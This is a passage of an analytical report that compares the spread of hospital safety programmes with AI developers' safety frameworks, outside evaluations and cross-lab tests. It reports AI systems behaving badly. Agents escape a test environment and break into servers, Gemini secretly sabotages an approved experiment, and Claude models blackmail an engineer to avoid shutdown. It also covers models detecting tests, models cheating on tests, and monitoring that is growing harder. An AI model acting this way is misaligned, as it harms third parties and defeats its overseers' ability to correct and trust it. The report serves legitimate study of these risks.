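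This explanation fits the checklist's effect on deaths in rich countries fairly well, since neither Ontario nor Keystone Surgery came close to the pilot's result. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals suggests that the difference between Ontario's and Keystone Surgery's results could be due to chance (P is about 0.09), so there may be no real difference for leadership or feedback to explain. South Carolina's result differs clearly from Keystone Surgery's, but it comes from a weak comparison.

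The fall in complications in the pilot is too large to be due to chance, so a sceptic would have to attribute it to the choice of hospitals or the way researchers counted complications. PROMPT, the maternity training from Bristol, fits the chance explanation better because its early success did not recur in the Scottish trial, though poor delivery of the training could also explain the Scottish result.

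Luck and background trends do not explain the line-infection programme's results well. In the original project at Johns Hopkins, infections fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero. If luck and trends had been the main cause of that result and Michigan's, the randomised trial in the Adventist hospitals should have found little effect, but it found a reduction of 81%.

Biased counting could still have inflated that result. Chopra and Shojania point out that doctors who believe they have prevented infections may suspect them less often and take fewer blood samples. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because only doctors in the programme group have a new reason to feel confident. Researchers can check for it by comparing how many blood samples each group took. The bias probably doesn't account for most of an 81% reduction, but it could account for some.

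An inflated pilot result also can't explain why BetterBirth's staff improved their practice so much without reducing deaths, because one randomised trial measured both. The explanation for the African hospital's skipped oximeter checks isn't a guess, because observers saw that it lacked oximeters. In the English intensive care units, luck may have exaggerated the improvement in the one transformed unit, but it can't explain why so many other units used the checklist only after the line was in.

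Exaggerated pilot results and differences in context can also combine to make an intervention less effective elsewhere than expected. If the true effects in the invented pilot were only two-thirds of those recorded, the region would prevent 0.56 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, not 0.84, even before accounting for any shortage of leadership. A planner should therefore lower the estimate from a surprising pilot before adjusting it for local conditions.

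Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating a programme, with a comparison group, in hospitals much like the original ones. An exaggerated effect would shrink in these hospitals too, but an effect that depends on context should stay large and shrink only in different settings. The Adventist trial comes close to such a test for line infections. For surgical deaths, Ontario's results are a poor substitute, because deaths in the pilot fell most in its four hospitals in low- and middle-income countries.

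## How safety frameworks have spread among AI developers

AI developers have been copying one another's safety policies since 2023. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a government summit in Seoul, more than a dozen companies promised to write their own.

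At least 12 companies had a safety framework by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled that year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). They include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI, as well as smaller developers such as Cohere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. Two of China's best-known developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

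Pressure to join probably helped frameworks spread, as it did with the infection programme in Michigan. Companies that had made a promise in front of governments would have been embarrassed to break it, although six did.

### What a framework contains

Companies give these policies different names, but most have four parts:

- capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon;
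- tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold;
- the safeguards the company must have in place if it has, such as filters on the model's output or stronger protection against theft of the model;
- governance, meaning who decides, who checks the decision and what the company tells the public.

Most companies watch for two to four kinds of danger, usually including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meta's framework has one of the more concrete thresholds, which is whether a model could break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help.

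Stelling and colleagues think a framework should begin with the largest risk the company is willing to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. In an invented example, a developer accepts no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. Its researchers estimate that a model scoring above 60% on a test of laboratory skills would exceed that limit unless filters stop 99% of dangerous requests. If a new model scores 65% and the filters stop only 95%, the developer holds the model back until they stop 99%.

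In practice, all 12 companies scored below 25% for defining the risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" in their frameworks without explaining how to measure them.

### How the published frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% for a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas.

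| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
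| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every item combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had written for each item, which would score three times the median. Because the frameworks are public, a company could copy much of the text in a few weeks. But nobody has shown that provisions written for different companies would work well together, and the company would still need the staff and money to carry them out.

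Governance has the widest gap between the median and the combined best score, at 55 percentage points. Only Anthropic describes in detail a senior executive responsible for these risks, and seven of the 12 frameworks don't mention internal audit. Banks and airlines commonly have these arrangements, so AI companies could adopt them without waiting for new research. In risk analysis, even the combined best score is only 39%, which suggests nobody yet has a good method to copy. Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of danger that are not already on its list.

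The low totals partly reflect a deliberately demanding standard. Other industries developed their practices over decades, often by learning from accidents. The scores also depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. The scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they had assessed.

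A more basic limitation is that Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents. A company could earn a good score for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. The choice of evidence greatly affects the rankings. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers what companies do and publish outside their frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. Meta had written firmer promises about modelling threats and monitoring its models after release.

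### What companies did after publishing

xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. An earlier draft of the framework had also included specific capability thresholds. xAI removed them from the final version, published in August 2025, by which time Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

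There is also evidence that some companies follow their frameworks. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. This is how a framework's if-then rule is meant to work. But the three companies might have done the same without a written policy. Bengio and colleagues base this account on the companies' own reports, and they caution that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

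Earlier voluntary commitments give a rough idea of how often AI companies follow through. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored what the companies had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft. Some of them may have had good security and not disclosed it because the details could help attackers, but outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that did nothing.

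Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions to companies' frameworks had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. A weaker commitment could be a local adaptation, if the original rule was unworkable or guarded against the wrong thing. It could also be adaptive resistance, in which the company keeps a framework but removes the parts that might delay a release. A published list of changes, with a reason for each, would help readers tell which it was. Several companies measure the risk from their models relative to what competitors have already released, so if one company lowers its standard, others could have a reason to lower theirs.

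### Laws that require a framework

Governments have begun to turn voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risks. These companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but the Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign.

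California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only inside the company. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would legally count as a violation. xAI's failure to publish its Grok 4 results did not test this, because the law was not yet in force.

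New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it was due to take effect at the start of 2027. It too requires large developers to publish a safety policy, and it gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company can hardly break its promise if it says that it "may consider" pausing development at a certain threshold, rather than that it "will pause". Most of the 12 frameworks already used this kind of tentative language for their most important decisions before the California law took effect. The European code gives some protection against this by setting criteria for a framework's contents, but that protection depends on officials being willing to reject vague documents.

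### How far the Ontario comparison goes

The nearest hospital equivalent to these laws is Ontario's order that hospitals report their use of a surgical checklist. Hospitals there reported almost perfect use, but nobody audited their reports and deaths did not fall significantly. A developer that publishes a framework and reports following it is in much the same position. The 12 published frameworks are therefore evidence of adoption, the first of the four questions in the opening section, but provide little evidence on the other three.

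The comparison with surgical checklists is less useful for judging compliance. A surgical checklist has much the same steps in every hospital, so an observer in any operating room can count how many are completed. Each AI developer writes its own framework, so a company that keeps every promise in a weak framework could still do less to prevent harm than a competitor that breaks a few promises in a strict one.

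Frameworks also have no equivalent of the eight-hospital pilot. That study had flaws, but Ontario's officials could point to hospitals where deaths had fallen after teams began using the checklist. Nobody has measured a fall in harm at the first AI developers to adopt frameworks. In Cartwright's terms, there is still no evidence that the policy works somewhere, so it is too early to ask why it failed to work elsewhere.

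Such a measurement may never be possible for the worst harms, which would be far rarer than the roughly 700 deaths that Ontario's researchers could count in three months. Suppose that each of 12 developers has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that a good framework would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 30% without frameworks and about 55% with them. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence that the frameworks had worked, and getting clearer evidence would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen.

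Hospitals and AI developers also have different incentives. If a hospital neglects the checklist, its own patients suffer, and its surgeons have to face them. If a developer neglects its safety framework, the harm could fall mostly on people who have never used its products, while the developer itself loses out by delaying a release. Outside checks are therefore more important in AI than they were in Ontario.

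### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss many risks, because the risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on the model. An outsider who has only the model can't find out whether the company monitors every place where staff use it, or what staff do when the monitoring raises an alarm. Apollo, an evaluation company, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do embedded work. The hospital evidence supports the same point, though, since the researchers in Copenhagen and Adelaide found the gap between records and practice only by observing the operating rooms.

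Letting outsiders read internal documents is a partial step. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with access to non-public material. It published two versions of the review, the second covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Several companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic announced its arrangement in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

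| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six staff from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | Material and staff needed for an agreed assessment, in a secure on-site environment |
| Power over what evaluators publish | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can have confidential information redacted and ask for delays |
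| Information from talking to staff | Treated as part of the broader access | For Apollo, publishable only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The main difference is who decides what to investigate. An evaluator with an employee's access can come across a problem that nobody thought to include in the agreement. OpenAI's assessors work on set questions, such as whether training rewarded a model for undermining its developers' controls. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR chooses its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one large training run.

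Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That seems right if one takes "employee-level access" literally. Mowshowitz also has doubts about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks its role looks much like contract work. A narrow first project may still be sensible, since neither side has much experience with such arrangements, but one would then expect access to widen in later rounds.

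Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. One of them is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said money from a pooled fund or from government would be better. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the next contract, even if nobody asks it to.

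### What evaluators can publish

The clearest example of redaction in practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR gathered its evidence between 12 August and 29 October, so most of the work came before Anthropic announced the embedded team. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing.

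METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in reply that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

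McCandlish's reason is plausible and partly about safety, since faster progress at other companies could add to the risks METR was assessing. But removing the details also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and Anthropic decides what to remove. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's reasoning without making the details public.

Even with heavy redaction, the assessment gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of two. In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. The public description was accurate, but a reader would probably have imagined a lower number. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested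 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR based this assessment on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got better access than it had expected.

At OpenAI, the rule about conversations with staff could matter as much as redaction. If an engineer told an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If the logs were unclear and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers that the company had declined and how this limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and staff from being quoted carelessly, but it also makes it harder to publish the kind of information that observers in intensive care units learned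 mainly by talking to nurses.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The parties could still disagree about what is confidential, since the most unfavourable findings will often involve confidential facts. Publication is only part of the purpose. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) points out that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

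### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers gave conflicting accounts of what happened to people who did that work.

The dispute followed an incident that OpenAI revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. At the start of October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

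OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly identify the information.

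The researchers reject that account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that the way the company communicated about their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

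The public evidence is not enough to decide between the two accounts. A company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, including secrets that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic. Even if the dismissal was justified, staff who see a researcher lose a job after dealing with an outside evaluator may become more cautious. It is not known whether this happened at OpenAI. A confidential survey of its safety staff, run by someone outside the company, would be better evidence than either side's statement.

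Another change at OpenAI that summer affected the people who carry out its framework. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that in August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. A reorganisation need not weaken the work, and could even bring it closer to the people who train the models. But an outsider who compared only the framework's text before and after could not detect the change.

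Both events involve one company in one year, so they can't show how AI developers in general treat their safety staff. But they are relevant to OpenAI's embedded assessors, who began work there a few weeks later. Michigan's nurses could threaten to call the programme's organisers, probably because they believed senior people would back them for going outside the unit. OpenAI's assessors will need its engineers to believe something similar.

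## Tests of AI evaluations and safety training across laboratories and models

Under a frontier safety framework, a developer may promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain test score. A small change in how staff run the test can then determine whether the promise takes effect. Laboratories also run their tests on each other's models, which may respond to the questions in ways the test's designers did not expect.

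English intensive care units applied the same definitions of a line infection and still produced figures that were hard to compare. Two AI laboratories can likewise get different results from the same questions, because they may differ in:

- the prompt, such as whether it tells the model to reason step by step;
- the tools the model can use, such as a program for running code;
- the number of attempts, and whether one success is enough;
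- access, since outsiders often lack features that a developer's own staff can use;
- scoring, which may be the work of a person or of another AI model.

### One model, three scores

The number of attempts can greatly change a score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested basic reliability with 136 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They added three close variants of each and asked 18 models each of the 544 questions six times.

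| What counts as success | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| One attempt at one question is correct | 96% to 98% |
| At least one of 16 attempts is correct (four at each of the four versions) | 100% |
| All 16 attempts are correct | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 86% |

Three laboratories could therefore truthfully report about 100%, 97% and 86% for the same model. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, the model would get all 16 attempts right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure of 86% is higher because the errors are concentrated in certain questions, especially those that require looking at a picture.

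Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these error rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly.

How an evaluation should score repeated attempts depends on the danger it tests for. Someone using a model to break into a network can try again after each failure, so an evaluation of that ability should count the model as capable if it succeeds once in many attempts. A safeguard has to hold against every attempt. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still bypass models' safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, so a single-attempt test would make the same safeguards look about 93% effective.

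### Joint exercises by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and these institutes have run joint exercises to agree on methods. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot on one model that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led before the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The second exercise covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry.

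The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task. Nine institutes and government offices took part, from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The main aim of the exercise was to improve testing methods, but *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports the test results.

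Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, while others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a request to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. People fluent in each language scored the results, as did two other AI models.

The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%, whereas the best results in the previous exercise, which used conversations, were about 99%. The larger model did not necessarily behave dangerously in the other 54% of tasks, because a model also failed a harmless task if it refused to do it or could not use the tools. In English, such execution failures affected about 30% of harmless tasks.

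The AI judges disagreed with the human scorers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually more lenient, so a laboratory that relied on them would tend to rate its model as safer than human scorers would. In some tasks, the agent began carrying out a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. The human scorers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

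People also disagreed with each other. Seah and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Whether that is a leak or good service depends on what the scorer thinks the user wanted. Other differences came from the materials. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the task relied on, and a simulated version of the code-hosting site GitHub did not accept search terms that the real site accepts.

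Each model also attempted each task only once per language. With 156 tasks, a 46% pass rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points from chance alone, so most of the differences between languages are hard to interpret.

### Changing one setting at a time

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led the other part of the exercise, which tested hacking ability. British, European and Australian testers gave two models 119 puzzles from two published sets, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time.

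| Setting changed | Effect on the share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions about reasoning | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |
| More randomness in the model's output | Lower for one model, little change for the other |
| Doubling the amount of text the model could use | Almost none |
| Using the harder set of puzzles instead of the easier one | Much lower for both models |

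This is mildly reassuring for anyone comparing results from laboratories with slightly different set-ups. However, the models solved so few of the harder puzzles that a worse set-up could hardly have lowered the score. Removing a tool may also have made little difference because the two main tools could do many of the same jobs.

Repeated attempts at the same puzzle often gave different results. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did the same on 39. Two laboratories that ran each puzzle once could therefore report quite different lists of the puzzles the same model can solve. The uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

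The institutes agreed on a set-up and deliberately departed from it. A harder test would give several institutes only a written description of an evaluation and compare what they build, because a written plan can leave out important details, as Michigan's did.

Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since jointly tested how agents leak data during routine work, when nobody is trying to trick them. Singapore AISI says the two institutes wanted to use more realistic tasks and tools, and to look more closely at why human and automated scorers disagree.

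### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on their own models and the other's public models. They switched off some of the outer safeguards, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. Because each company used its own tests, the exercise shows how a test performs on a competitor's model, but not whether two companies running the same test would get the same result.

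OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse at resisting attempts to extract forbidden content. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong. Which behaviour is safer depends on how heavily the scorer penalises refusals.

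Anthropic tested the models in thousands of simulated conversations with Claude-based agents and in scenarios built by hand. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, which summarises Anthropic's half of the work, reports that o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse. Both companies rated o3 highly in several areas, which is more convincing than praise from its developer alone.

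The companies gave several reasons why the scores are not fully comparable, including errors by OpenAI's automated grader. In an example OpenAI published, a landlord asks how to turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants. After reading many of these cases, OpenAI concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on this test. The errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, perhaps because the grader was most accurate on blunt refusals.

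For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI's testers searched for conversations that caused trouble for particular OpenAI models, then replayed them to Claude. Claude's good result is weak evidence that it is more robust than those models, because nobody had searched as hard for Claude's weaknesses.

Anthropic's testers had less access to OpenAI's models than to their own. Some of their tests require writing the first words of the model's reply, which OpenAI's public interface does not allow. Most of the tests also used a text-based set-up that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations and may have disadvantaged its reasoning models. Embedded assessors could avoid some of these problems because they can ask for better access. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude models for scoring, which could introduce bias in either direction.

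### A scenario run on models from six developers

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) covered more companies in a successor study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They built simulated workplaces to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The team included researchers from Anthropic and UK AISI.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so in one. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but most of them sometimes interfered and told the team.

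Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these figures. They had searched for a scenario that produced striking behaviour, and had refined it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might show a similar weakness in a different scenario. The zero for Opus 4.5 is more informative than the other zeros, because they had refined the scenario against that model too. Even so, no cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

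The scenario resembles a hospital pilot whose organisers chose the sites most likely to show a large effect. The Gemini result is good evidence that the behaviour can happen, but a poor estimate of how often it would happen in other simulations or at work.

### Whether safety training carries over

Safety training also needs to carry over from the situations in which developers train a model to those in which people use it. Bengio and colleagues note that this becomes harder as models act more independently in more varied settings.

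Nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough when people mainly used models for chat. But in tests where the Claude 4 models acted as agents, they sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that this gap in the training was largely responsible.

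Researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it then misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training data are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI avoids the harmful act | 30 million tokens | 15% |
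| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of those reasoned examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but Anthropic also ran a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on advice reduced misbehaviour in that audit, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. However, it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, although the two models differ in other ways too.

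A hospital that improves only the practices in its audit ends up in a similar position. Its score rises, but the rest of its care may be no better, and the score is no longer a good guide to it. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of AI training risky because it makes remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

The causes differ, however. Hospital staff know what inspectors measure and may take time away from other patients to improve it, as the English eye clinic did. Anthropic's researchers chose Claude's training data, and the models they used had finished their initial training before the test was published, so the models had no information about what it measured. Performance on the separate audit also did not improve, whereas the eye clinic's neglected patients became worse off.

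AI developers can train several copies of one model on different data and test each copy on situations kept out of training. This gives them an advantage over health ministries, which can't copy a hospital.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. When they left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. More varied training data also seemed to help. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary training conversations improved the model's behaviour as an agent, even though it didn't need the tools in those conversations.

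This evidence all comes from one developer, mostly from experiments on its small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues say other organisations may get different results because their models and training methods differ, and they call for replication at other laboratories. Until then, the evidence shows only that the method has worked somewhere, in Cartwright's sense, and a competitor would still need to find out whether it has the same support factors.

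### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

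Models vary a lot in how often they say they might be in a test. In the scenario about the disputed experiment, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced this suspicion in 12 of 20 runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in five, and no other developer's model did so in more than two. A model that voices this suspicion may not be sure of it. Measuring how well a model can tell a test from real work would also require knowing how often it voices the same suspicion during real work. If Gemini 3.1 Pro also did so in about 60% of real tasks, its suspicions would not help distinguish tests from real work.

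A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort a result. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured rate will be (0.96 × 1%) + (0.04 × 10%), or about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, the rate in use will be about 9.6%, about seven times as high.

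In principle, Pearl and Bareinboim's formula could correct for this by giving more weight to the runs without suspicion. But only about 20 of 500 test runs would be free of suspicion. If the model misbehaved in two of those 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 30%. The correction also assumes that testers know when a model suspects a test, and they can usually count only the suspicions it puts into words. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, but they accept that this cannot rule out subtler awareness.

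Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. In the institutes' joint exercise, one agent followed a request to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number, while describing the task as a simulation. It might have refused if the application had seemed real. Models can also distort a score by cheating on a test, and UK AISI treats the number of attempts it detects as a lower bound.

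Recognising a test does not by itself show bad intent, and a model that recognises one may or may not behave differently as a result. Many people would also be suspicious of a simulated website that behaves oddly, or a story in which every clue points towards blackmail. Seah and colleagues attribute much of the awareness they saw to how they had designed the tools.

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show why suspicion and behaviour need to be measured separately. The model secretly interfered in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in four of the other eight. If it behaved well only when it suspected a test, one would expect less interference in the runs where it voiced suspicion. Twenty runs are far too few to show that suspicion made no difference, and Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that the same reading of the scenario led to both the suspicion and the interference.

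A better test would run the same tasks with and without the telltale signs and compare the model's behaviour. A difference would show that the signs matter, but showing that the model was trying to mislead anyone would take further evidence, such as reasoning about how to pass the test. Realistic tasks are expensive to build, and a more capable model may notice smaller flaws in them. Developers can also monitor models doing real work. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use as well as testing them. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns, based on the institute's own pre-release tests, that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

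## From AI developers to the organisations that deploy their systems

A developer's safety tests describe a model before anyone else has put it to work. The organisation that deploys the model may then change:

- the users, who may be worried patients instead of professional testers;
- the data, such as records that staff fill in differently from those the developer used;
- the instructions that tell the model what job it is doing;
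- the connected tools, which can turn a wrong answer into a wrong prescription;
- the model itself, if the deployer trains it further on its own examples;
- the people watching for harm, who may be busy ward staff with no safety team behind them.

Hospital prediction tools are the best-measured case because a hospital eventually learns which patients fell ill and can compare that with the software's predictions. A bank, by contrast, may never find out which customers its chatbot misled.

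### Epic's first sepsis model

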